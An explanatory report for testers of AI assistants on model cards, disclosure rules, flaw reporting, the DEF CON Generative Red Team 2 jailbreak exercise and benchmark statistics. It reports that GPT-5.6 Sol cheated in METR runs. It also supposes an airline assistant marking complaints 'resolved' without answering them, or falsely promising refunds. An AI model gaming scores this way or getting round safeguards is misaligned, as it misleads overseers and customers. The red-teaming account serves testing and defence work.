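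The *Atlas* also has a larger, automated part. Mamirov and colleagues had software search the public web for documentation on 50 models. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, how complete it was on each topic. Topics are weighted differently. Deception, hallucinations and child safety are worth four points each, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points per topic. They lost 148 (74%) on deception, 124 (62%) on hallucinations and 116 (58%) on child safety.

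These scores are best treated as rough. The whole exercise cost less than three dollars, and the paper reports no human check of the language models' judgements. It describes a scheme with 23 subsections, but its table of weights lists 36. "Absent" means only that the search found nothing, so a developer could lose points for a test it had published somewhere unexpected.

A larger study, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 had some safety content. The most common safety subjects were information security (288 cards) and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers (256). Harmful bias appeared in 183.

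But Chae and colleagues found this content by searching for keywords, so a card with the sentence "This model may generate harmful content" could count. They complain that safety sections often consist of such disclaimers, with no evaluation method or observed failure, so the share of cards that report an actual safety test could be well below 75%. They also found that a model's popularity had essentially no relation to how much its card covered, while the developer's identity mattered a lot. If the airline's assistant ran on a popular open-weight model, the tester could not assume that somebody had checked it.

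For a tester who uses a large developer's model, an audit of companies sounds more promising than an audit of model cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure questions. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Its method is more careful than the *Atlas*'s, because people reviewed each piece of information that the researchers' AI agents found, and the researchers asked the companies to clarify their practices.

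The fall in the average is harder to interpret. The researchers replaced the old list of questions, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, says that they set a higher standard for several questions. Some companies clearly disclosed less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not. The average alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less and how much came from the harder test.

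The total score is nearly irrelevant to the airline. Only five of the 100 questions concern the model's risks, and many of the others are about training data, electricity, staff and customers. IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that it tested how its model handles an insistent passenger. The more useful finding is that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. Missing test settings are a problem even for the weaknesses that a developer names.

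xAI, the developer of the Grok models, also received very different scores in the index and the *Atlas*. The index gave it 14 out of 100, tied with Midjourney for the lowest score, while the *Atlas* gave it about 80%. The two scores measure different things, since the *Atlas* gives 45% of its marks to safety evaluation and critical risks. A tester who used only one of them to judge xAI's openness could conclude either that the company is open or that it isn't.

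*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) is the most recent comparison and covers the most relevant documents. It summarises 22 model and system cards, gathered with supporting material in September 2026, as trading cards. The system cards average about 30,700 words. Some labs report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful, and two labs that use the same benchmark may run it under different conditions. The trading cards are too small for a tester to learn from them why a topic is missing, but the comparison does show that the gaps differ from lab to lab, even among the newest models.

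### Why the more candid developer can look worse

Mamirov and colleagues give reasons why documentation remains sparse. Good documentation takes staff time and requires teams that normally work apart to cooperate, and a detailed account can reveal how a company trains its models. Companies also face little accountability, because users have no practical way to check whether a card is complete.

Ranking companies puts some pressure on them, but perhaps not much. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an especially low rank but gain little from a high one. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and may have ranked higher because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

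A developer that looks hard for weaknesses and publishes them gives its critics more to quote. Suppose the airline is choosing between two models. The first developer tests 50 topics, and its model has a weakness in 15% of them. The second tests only 10, and its model has a weakness in 30%. If both developers find 80% of the weaknesses in the topics they test and publish all they find, the first card will list six weaknesses on average and the second two or three. The first card will list more than twice as many weaknesses even though the first model has them at half the rate.

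According to Workroom Productions (2026), a software tester's website, Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 had six pages of assessment, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200. Mythos Preview was by far the more capable model, but a buyer who counted reported problems would probably have judged it the worse one.

To compare two models, the airline should use only topics that both developers tested under reasonably similar conditions. Campsie and colleagues found relatively little clean evidence of this kind, so running the same few tests on both models may be quicker.

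If a developer publishes its failures along with its successes, the tester has less reason to suspect that a missing result was bad. If every result in a card is flattering, the model may be excellent, the developer may have left out the failures, or the tests may have been too easy. The tester can't rule out any of these from the card alone.

### What the law makes public

The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now limit developers' freedom to say nothing, but both laws are mostly about disasters and apply mainly to the largest models. Chae and colleagues give the thresholds as 10^25 training operations for the EU law and 10^26 for California's.

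The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It divides information by audience:

- **The public** gets a summary of the content used to train the model, which the Act itself requires. For models with "systemic risk", those above the threshold, a developer that has signed the Code also publishes a summary of its safety framework and of its report on the model. It has to do this only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive material.
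- **Regulators** get the full safety and security report, which goes to the EU's AI Office. They can also ask for further technical documentation.
- **Companies that build on the model** get documentation meant to give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. The Code encourages developers to publish this information but doesn't require it.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to disclose more. A developer covered by the law must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version. The report gives basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also publish the safety framework they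 follow. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and all developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to it.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk also covers large-scale dangers. An assistant that promises refunds to anyone who insists would fall well short of both definitions, so a developer can comply with both laws and publish nothing about it. These laws may make the published list less representative of everyday failures, because they push developers to report on the subjects their cards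 already cover best.

Earlier promises to publish were voluntary, and companies have sometimes published late. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Google was significantly late with its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that the delay led British lawmakers to question the company's public commitments. A tester who starts work in the week of a release may find no report yet.

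If the airline operates in the EU, the most useful part of these rules is the documentation for companies that build on a model. The airline can ask the model's developer for it, and can also ask whether the developer tested if the model gives way when a customer insists on something false and, if so, on which checkpoint and in how many conversations. An answer of "yes, in 500 conversations, and it gave way in two" would justify giving the refund test lower priority. If the developer says no or doesn't reply, the tester's 30% estimate stays the same.

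## Telling a single failure from a flaw in the model

Suppose the developer doesn't reply, and the airline's tester runs the refund test anyway. In the sixth conversation, the assistant gives in and tells an insistent passenger that the money is on its way. From this one transcript, the tester knows that the assistant can fail this way, but not how often it does or whether its developer would expect it to.

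### Failures, vulnerabilities and flaws

A single failure is one bad output. To get a failure rate, the tester has to run the test many more times and count every conversation, including the ones where nothing went wrong.

The term *vulnerability* comes from computer security. MITRE, the US nonprofit that manages the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE), uses the term for a problem that somebody can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a passenger could make the airline's assistant show another passenger's passport number, that would be a vulnerability, and one demonstration would be enough to justify an urgent fix.

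Many of the failures that matter to an airline involve no attacker, such as when a passenger asks about baggage and gets the wrong allowance. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the word *flaw* for problems like this, defined as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope declared in the documentation. Intent means what the model is for and how well it should work. Scope means its limits, including known problems that the developer doesn't expect to fix soon. One of their examples is a malware detector whose developer declares that it misses 10% of malicious files. A single missed file is then an expected error, but evidence that the detector misses 30% would reveal a flaw.

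Some failures are unacceptable even once, as Cattell and colleagues acknowledge. An airline might decide that its model must never tell passengers to ignore the cabin crew, and one transcript of it doing so would then be enough to show a flaw. For most other failures, the tester needs to know how often they happen.

### Why 99% is not very reassuring

If the airline's assistant gets a million requests a year that it ought to refuse and correctly refuses 99% of them, it will still wrongly grant 10,000. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) makes the same point about the most widely used models, which could refuse 99% of the prompts that call for toxic text and still produce it billions of times. If every prompt that produced toxic text counted as a vulnerability, a developer might have to disclose billions of them separately, even if they all had the same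 cause.

A single failure is easy to find even when a model succeeds 99% of the time. At that rate, a tester will need about 100 attempts on average to get one, so a tester who gets one bad answer in 100 attempts has learned very little beyond the 99% figure.

### Why a flaw needs a declared intent

McGregor and colleagues point out that developers usually publish a model's measured properties without declaring what the model is for. Under the definition of a flaw, this means that strictly speaking nobody can show that the model has one. A tester who finds a harmful use can compare it only with their own expectations. This gives developers a reason to be vague, because declaring less about a model's purpose makes it harder to show that the model has a flaw.

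Cattell and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for general-purpose models. A "common use" clause would bring a use within the model's scope once enough people had adopted it, even if the developer never planned for it. They would also have independent adjudicators settle disputes, since a developer could otherwise dismiss any report as out of scope.

The airline doesn't have to wait for either reform, because Cattell and colleagues allow the company deploying a system to declare its intent. The airline could write "The assistant promises a refund only when the fare rules allow one" and set a maximum failure rate. A higher rate of false promises would then be a flaw in the airline's service, whatever the developer's card contains. Even without that statement, frequent false promises would still be a weakness worth fixing.

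### Generative Red Team 2

These ideas had a public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, which runs AI events there, invited attendees to test OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo ran with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people took part in the event, Generative Red Team 2, and prepared 200 reports over two days. The organisers paid them $7,400 from a prize pool of $10,000.

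AI Village wanted sets of examples that showed a tendency toward bad behaviour, because a developer can dismiss any one example as a fluke. At the previous year's event, participants had looked for single examples. Staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that studies safety, acted as the company receiving the reports. At first, they paid for a report only if it gave them a good reason to change OLMo's model card.

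The organisers had written a new card for the event, combining benchmark results with statements of what the system was meant to do. McGregor and colleagues write that its claims were "intentionally lofty and unachievable", so that participants would have plenty to attack. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. Shea-Blymyer's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* quotes another claim, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. The organisers explain in AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* that they also left out many details on purpose, hoping participants would find the omissions.

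The panel judged each report on three criteria, which AI Village's *Rubric* defines as follows:

- **Significance** was whether the report described a violation of the card that called for a change to the card or the model.
- **Evidence** was whether the participant had built a sound dataset. The panel wanted to know how they had sampled the prompts, what they had altered and how many they had run.
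- **Consistency** was whether the results agreed with published evaluations of the model.

McGregor and colleagues describe consistency slightly differently, as whether the behaviour violated the documentation. In the rubric, the best result for consistency was "unknown", meaning no published evaluation covered the behaviour. Participants who contradicted an existing evaluation faced a higher standard of proof.

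The organisers were therefore steering people towards subjects that the card left out. The panel's advice, in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, had much the same effect. It suggested picking a hazardous use, trying to repeat a past incident, testing for groups of people the benchmarks ignored, or breaking down an average to find who had the worst results. The airline's tester could use any of these methods with a system card. But they are mostly ways of finding unlisted weaknesses, so they give little support to premise 2, the claim that the listed ones are the better choice.

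The most common reason for rejection was that a participant had demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing it was systematic. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review because the problem wasn't significant enough. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), the judges assessed every report by hand and worked nonstop through the weekend.

After half a day, the organisers raised the bounty from $50 to $500 for a report that showed where the card needed to change, and added a $50 bounty for a single valid prompt that produced a violation. They then reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, so the panel soon stopped paying $50 for them, but a jailbreak could still earn $500 if it revealed a general failure.

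McGregor and colleagues think the small payments were worthwhile, and believe one security engineer would have given up without them. He went on to win two $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize, and earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid. Very few people can have met the higher standard, because even the whole $7,400 would have covered $500 bounties for only 14 of the 200 reports.

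In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley reproduces the feedback he got on an early report. The judges asked him to quote the part of the model card he thought was wrong and to compare the card's failure rate with the one he had observed. One of his later reports led the panel to amend the card, which had given a refusal rate of 90% for malicious requests. The panel added that a particular change to the wording could reduce this rate to between 66% and 72%, which means the model failed about three times as often. Because the panel recorded this condition, later testers could use Farley's result as a known sensitivity.

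### The legal-advice report and the filter setting

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single report without disputing any of the card's figures. He noticed that the card didn't cover legal advice. He remembered a story about a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for research, so he posed as a lawyer and asked OLMo to summarise laws that didn't exist. OLMo did so, and gave a bill number for a fictitious Nevada law on "AI sanitation".

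Shea-Blymyer sent in eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges said he was close but needed 20, so he wrote 12 more. The panel then added a warning to the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

The Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in other documentation, which the participants hadn't seen. The report still improved the card, but it was less of a discovery than it appeared. The airline's tester could make the same mistake by reading a system card but missing the developer's usage policy.

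While processing the reports, the panel also found that the filter was set more permissively than expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse. OLMo could still answer, because the software didn't insert a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and nobody had told the participants about it. Many of their reports were partly about how the organisers had connected the two models, rather than about OLMo itself. The airline also has a filter, so its tester needs to find out which part failed before telling the developer that its model has a flaw.

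### The missing comparison group

Generative Red Team 2 shows that people can use a model card to find problems that its developer considers worth documenting. It doesn't show that the card helped them find more problems, or more serious ones, because no comparison group tested the same system without it. The organisers also reserved the $500 bounties for reports that called for a change to the card. They had filled the card with claims they expected to be false, so violations of it were probably easier to find than violations of an ordinary developer's card would be.

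A better test would give the card to a random half of the testers and allow everyone the same amount of time. Judges who didn't know which testers had the card could then count the serious problems each group found. The testers should also be more varied, because most participants at DEF CON, a hacking conference, concentrated on getting past the safeguards, and an airline's customers would mostly run into other problems.

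The organisers write in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* that they had assumed the evaluations behind the card were accurate, but later found that faulty evaluations could give false assurance. Some apparent violations may therefore have come from a bad measurement in the card, even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

### How many failures are too many?

Suppose the developer's card implies that the model wrongly agrees to 1% of refund demands. The airline's tester writes 200 refund conversations in advance, runs each one once and gets 8 failures. A 1% rate would produce 2 failures on average, but the tester could have been unlucky.

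If every trial has the same 1% chance of failing, and no trial affects another, the chance of exactly k failures is:

P(k failures) = C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200 − k)

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 200 trials fail. Adding the results for k = 8 through 200 gives about 0.001, so a model that met the documented rate would fail 8 or more trials in about one of every thousand such tests.

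| Failures in 200 trials | Chance of at least that many if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 5.2% |
| 6 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 0.1% |

A tester willing to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm would therefore need at least six failures. Eight failures are strong evidence that the assistant does worse than the card implies, but they give only a rough idea of how much worse. The best estimate of the failure rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7% to 7.7%.

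If the tester sees no failures in n trials, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. This comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of no failures when the true failure rate is p, equal to 0.05 and solving for p. After 200 trials without a failure, the bound is 1.5%, so the tester can't yet conclude that the rate is at most 1%. That would take about 300 trials without a failure, and a bound of one in a thousand would take about 3,000.

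The trials also have to be independent. Running 20 prompts ten times each gives 200 results, but one prompt that always fails would produce ten failures. The formula would greatly overstate the evidence about refund demands in general.

The source of the card's 1% also matters. If the developer promised a maximum of 1%, the tester can compare the results directly with that limit. But if the developer saw one failure in 100 trials, its estimate is very uncertain. Even if the developer's model and the airline's assistant had the same true failure rate, 8 or more of the 9 combined failures would fall among the airline's 200 trials about 14% of the time.

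### Choosing the prompts after seeing the results

Neither calculation works if the tester chooses which trials to count after seeing the results. Suppose the model fails 1% of the time and the tester gets 8 failures in 800 prompts. If the tester reports those 8 with only 192 of the successes, the result appears to be 8 failures in 200. The formula then gives a chance of 0.001, even though the model failed at its documented rate.

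A developer can make the opposite mistake. It might run 500 trials, get 10 failures, and then discard 200 prompts as unrealistic, including all 10 that failed. It could then report no failures in 300 trials and claim an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, even though the model failed in 2% of the original trials.

This doesn't require dishonesty. Rewriting prompts until something goes wrong is a sensible way to explore a model, and Shea-Blymyer did much the same. His 20 prompts were good evidence that OLMo would invent laws, and they justified a warning. They don't show how often a lawyer's ordinary question would get an invented answer, because he developed them by looking for prompts that made OLMo invent laws.

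At Generative Red Team 2, the organisers kept a log of every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide trials that didn't support their claims. Keeping a log like this is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the prompts representative of normal use.

Choosing a subject after seeing the results causes a similar problem. Suppose the tester tries 50 subjects, with 200 trials on each, and the true failure rate is 1% for all of them. At least one subject will produce six or more failures about 55% of the time. The tester can instead use the first batch only to decide what to investigate, then write new prompts, set the number of trials and the definition of a failure in advance, and count only the new results.

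### What became of standard flaw reports

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes that every flaw report identify the system, describe what went wrong and how to reproduce it, and name the policy violated. For bad outputs, the report should also state how often they occur on relevant prompts. A central body would pass each report to everyone affected, because a flaw in one model is often present in others.

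Some of the same researchers have since built part of this. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Most of the systems collected only the model's name or left other details to free text, so a tester reading such a report might not be able to tell which version of the model it described.

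Their tool, FLARE-AI, creates one standard report that the user can send to several developers, incident databases and security bodies. Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw includes violations of an *implicit* policy, so a flaw can still be reported when the developer hasn't declared its intent. But the tool was still a demonstration when it came out on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports to only a few organisations. It keeps no central store of reports for testers to search, and its developers have not yet measured its effect on reporting.

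Some reports may also become public through CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities. FLARE-AI can send reports to the centre, which can issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes to alert companies and users, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This would help the airline if the flaw exposed passengers' data. A tendency to promise refunds probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't threaten anyone's security.

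Shared reports may give testers leads that cards lack. Shea-Blymyer's winning idea came from a story about a real lawyer, on a subject that the card omitted. But that is one case, and there seems to be no study comparing the two sources of leads. For now, the airline's tester could search the public AI Incident Database for failures by other customer-service assistants. Each incident would be a reason to write a test, but the tester would still need to run enough trials to find out how often the airline's assistant fails in that way.

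## Checking a stated weakness against benchmark results

Running several hundred trials takes time, so the airline's tester should first look for published benchmark results on the same weakness. These help only if premise 3 holds, meaning that the scores reflect the weakness and not the form of the test. A model can get a low score because it is bad at the task, but also because the answer key has mistakes, the software cut off long answers, or the scoring rule rejected good answers.

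Imagine that the developer's card describes the airline's model as less reliable at applying written rules in Portuguese than in English. The developer gives scores of 82% in English and 76% in Portuguese, on 300 questions in each language. The airline has many Brazilian customers, so the tester wants to know how far to trust this. The check has five steps:

1. Match the exact model and the exact version of the benchmark.
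2. Go from the total score to the questions that concern the weakness.
3. Compare the settings and the scoring rule.
4. Allow for sampling error.
5. Look for a result from a second organisation.

### Matching the model and the questions

A model name doesn't always identify exactly which model was tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), by Reuel, Chim and colleagues, presents a public tool that gathers and compares published benchmark results. In one of its examples, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, while another organisation, Arcadia Impact, reported 61.8%.

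But "Llama 3.2" refers to several models of very different sizes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four of them on the same large set of questions. The smallest got 22% right and the largest 65%. The two MMLU-Pro scores could therefore come from different models, in which case they don't contradict each other.

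Benchmark names cause the same problem. The 99.4% score reported for GPT-5 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, is actually for MATH-500, a smaller benchmark in the same family.

Once the names match, the tester needs the part of the benchmark that concerns the weakness. A model might get 92% of 950 ordinary questions right but only 40% of 50 questions about exceptions to a rule. Its total score of 89.4% would look fine, although airline customers argue about the exceptions. A small part of the benchmark gives a less precise estimate. With 20 right answers out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 55%.

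### Settings and scoring rules

Two settings matter for almost any benchmark. The *temperature* controls how random the model's word choices are. The *maximum number of tokens* (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) limits the length of an answer. If the limit is too low, the answer is cut off before its conclusion, and the scorer marks it wrong. Portuguese text usually takes more tokens than the same text in English, so using one limit for both languages could cause part of the 6-point gap. A scoring program that searches answers for "refund" and misses *reembolso* could also cause part of it.

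METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol are an extreme example of how much a finding can depend on the scoring rule. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated in some runs. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when METR counted it as success. Another way of scoring the cheating gave 71 hours. METR cautioned that the figures were not robust.

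A tester who saw only the highest time horizon would conclude that Sol handles very long tasks well, while one who saw only the lowest would rank it far lower. Testers would learn more from knowing that Sol cheats, which no single time horizon shows. An airline's assistant might cheat by marking a complaint "resolved" without answering the customer, which would improve its score if the airline measures success by counting resolved complaints.

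### Is a gap of 6 points real?

Each of the two scores depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test. The standard error of the difference between them, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

SE = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 300 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 300) ≈ 0.033

The standard error of the gap is about 3.3 percentage points, so the 6-point gap is only 1.8 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 12.5 points. If the model were equally good in both languages, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 7% of the time. The scores are therefore consistent with both no difference and a large one. The developer would need about 720 questions in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points.

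This calculation treats the two sets of questions as separate samples. If the Portuguese questions are translations of the English ones, the tester can learn more by comparing the results question by question. The model got 18 fewer right in Portuguese, which could mean it got 30 right only in English and 12 right only in Portuguese. The standard error would then be about 2.1 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce the gap. A card is unlikely to include these question-by-question results, but the airline could ask the developer for them.

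A tester deciding what to try next also needs less evidence than a developer announcing a result. Six points is still the best estimate of the gap, and wrong answers in Portuguese would affect many of this airline's customers. The scores are a good enough reason to run a test in Portuguese, but not to tell the airline that its assistant is worse in that language.

### What the public record lets a tester check

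If a second organisation ran the same benchmark with its own software and got a similar gap, a token limit or a scoring bug is a less likely explanation. The second result doesn't make a faulty answer key any less likely, because both organisations would have used the same one.

Reuel and colleagues measured how often such comparisons are possible. By 4 June 2026, their tool held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. It files each score under up to five levels:

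- a **family** of related benchmarks, such as MATH
- a **composite**, which presents several benchmarks together, such as the index published by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company
- a single **benchmark**, such as MATH-500
- a **split**, or part of a benchmark, such as the algebra questions
- a **metric**, or scoring rule, such as the share of correct answers

With all five, a reader can trace a claim like GPT-5's 99.4% to the evidence behind it. The five correspond fairly closely to the first three steps of the tester's check. But a score can be traceable and still be wrong. The same tool shows GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 ranging from 84.7% (from the website LLM Stats) to 98.9% (from Artificial Analysis). Even the Artificial Analysis figure differs slightly from the 99.4%, perhaps because the researchers average an organisation's scores over several settings when they compare organisations.

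The audit found that 96.5% of result entries (one model, one benchmark and one metric) lack at least one basic setting, usually both the temperature and the token limit. For *agentic* benchmarks, in which the model takes actions with tools, two further fields, for the evaluation's plan and its limits, are always blank. Results come from only one party for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so the fifth step usually fails. In 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) where at least two organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%.

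Only 7.2% of all pairings with more than one source show a gap above the threshold, probably because most of them have no shared metric to compare. The last figure therefore does not mean that half of all second results disagree. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models have results from two or more organisations, and only six entries differ by more than the threshold, so a second result on a popular benchmark will often agree with the first.

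The threshold itself is crude. Reuel and colleagues flag any gap larger than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and they acknowledge that this ignores sampling error. If two organisations each drew their own 100 questions and the model's true score was 79%, their results would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time by chance alone. With 1,000 questions each, this would happen less than 1% of the time. (If both used the same questions, chance would matter less, because only the randomness in the model's answers would remain.)

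The threshold can also miss differences that matter to a tester. If one organisation reports 99% and another 95%, the tool doesn't flag the gap because it is only 4 points, even though the second organisation's failure rate is five times as high.

The audit is also limited by its software, which correctly identified 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks in a check of 200 names of each kind. Some apparent disagreements may therefore come from treating two benchmarks as one, and the audit may have missed some real ones because the software split one benchmark in two. On 180 pairings with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. A blank setting means only that the setting is missing from the collected record, and some developers may have given the settings in a document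 that the software didn't capture.

When only one party reports a result, it is usually an outside group rather than the developer. But results reported only by the developer make up 15.1% of the agentic category, compared with 0.8% of the safety category. An assistant that changes bookings is an agent, so the airline needs outside results in the category where the developer is most often the only source.

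For most weaknesses, the tester will complete the first two steps and get stuck on the third or the fifth. That is a reason to trust the score less, but the weakness is still worth testing. The tester can write 50 questions about fare rules, have a Portuguese speaker translate them, and run both sets with the airline's own settings. A test that small would detect only a large gap between the two sets, but the tester would know exactly how it was run.

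### Four combinations of report and score

A low score here means one that implies more failures than the airline can accept. A model that leads every ranking with 90% still has a low score if the airline needs 99%. A weakness and a relevant benchmark score can combine in four ways.

| | Low benchmark score | High benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| The report states the weakness | Test it early, in the airline's own set-up | Find out whether the benchmark includes the situation in the report, then test that situation |
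| The report doesn't state it | Read some of the failed answers, and add a test if they are real failures | Leave it until later, but only for what the benchmark covers |

When a report states a weakness and also gives a low score for it, the two may not be independent evidence that the weakness exists. If the developer wrote the sentence about Portuguese because of the 76% score, the tester should count them as one piece of evidence.

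A model can have a stated weakness and still score well on a related benchmark. Claude Opus 5 could score well for harmless responses and still give over-long answers about harm reduction, because a scorer checking for harm has no reason to deduct marks for length. When the two seem to conflict, the tester should start from the developer's description of the behaviour, because the benchmark probably measured something else.

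Benchmarks can add to the report when a model scores low in an area where the developer states no weakness. The low score may point to a weakness that the developer overlooked or chose not to mention. It may also come from the form of the test, as with the cabin upgrade that a refusal-only scoring rule would reject. Some benchmarks, such as the hard version of HealthBench, are difficult on purpose. Reading twenty of the failed answers, if someone has published them, is usually the quickest way to find out which explanation applies.

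A high score with no stated weakness is a reason to spend testing time elsewhere. However, such scores cover very little of what the airline's assistant does. Nobody has published a score for how the model applies this airline's refund rules, so the benchmark results give no reason to skip testing that.

### Rating what each question demands

Even an accurate score on the relevant part of a benchmark may be hard to interpret, because questions usually require several abilities at once. A model could fail a question about fare rules because it can't follow the logic, doesn't know what a "fare class" is, or loses track of a long text. The tester would write a different test for each of these causes.

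Zhou and colleagues developed a method for separating such causes. They wrote 18 rating scales for the demands a question can make. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more, and comes with written descriptions and examples. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

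They then had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings correlated well with the ratings five people had agreed on (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect). GPT-4o's ratings give each question and benchmark a *demand profile*. The collection is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

The profiles are directly relevant to premise 3. One set of questions from civil service examinations is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but the questions also require a good deal of most other abilities, so a low score could come from something other than poor logic. Several benchmarks for reasoning about time had such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a fairly good model from a very good one.

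To get a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions for which that scale has the highest rating, or shares it. They work out how often the model succeeds at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve, which has this general form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here d is the demand of the question, a is the steepness of the curve, and θ is the model's ability. When the demand equals the ability, the chance of success is 50%.

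A model's average score depends on the benchmark's mix of questions, but its ability score, in principle, does not. For example, a large Llama model averaged 62% on questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science, and its ability score was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would have lowered the average to below 40% but left the ability score at 4.3.

In this way, the method can locate a weakness that a total score hides. Two models might both score 85%, with one failing across all kinds of questions and the other failing mainly when it has to work out what somebody else believes. Suppose a passenger writes, "My mother booked both seats and thinks I'm sitting next to her, but I'd rather not." Replying well depends more on understanding two people than on arithmetic, unlike working out an excess baggage fee. If the airline had the second model, the tester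 would know to write more conversations like this passenger's.

An ability of 4.3 can sound better than it is, because a model with that ability fails half the questions at level 4.3. If the steepness were 1.5, the model would succeed on about 88% of questions at level 3, and on 99% only at about level 1.2. An airline that wants a failure rate of 1% should therefore test well below the published ability as well as around it.

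### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would get a particular question right. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings and the model's results. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model got right was given a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

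| Questions to predict | AUROC | Typical error in the predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 4 points |

These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. The researchers trained a language model to make the same forecasts directly from the text. It did equally well on familiar tasks (0.84) but needed 300 hours of computing for each model instead of four seconds. It did worse on new tasks (0.79) and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The ratings seem to capture something more general than the wording of the questions.

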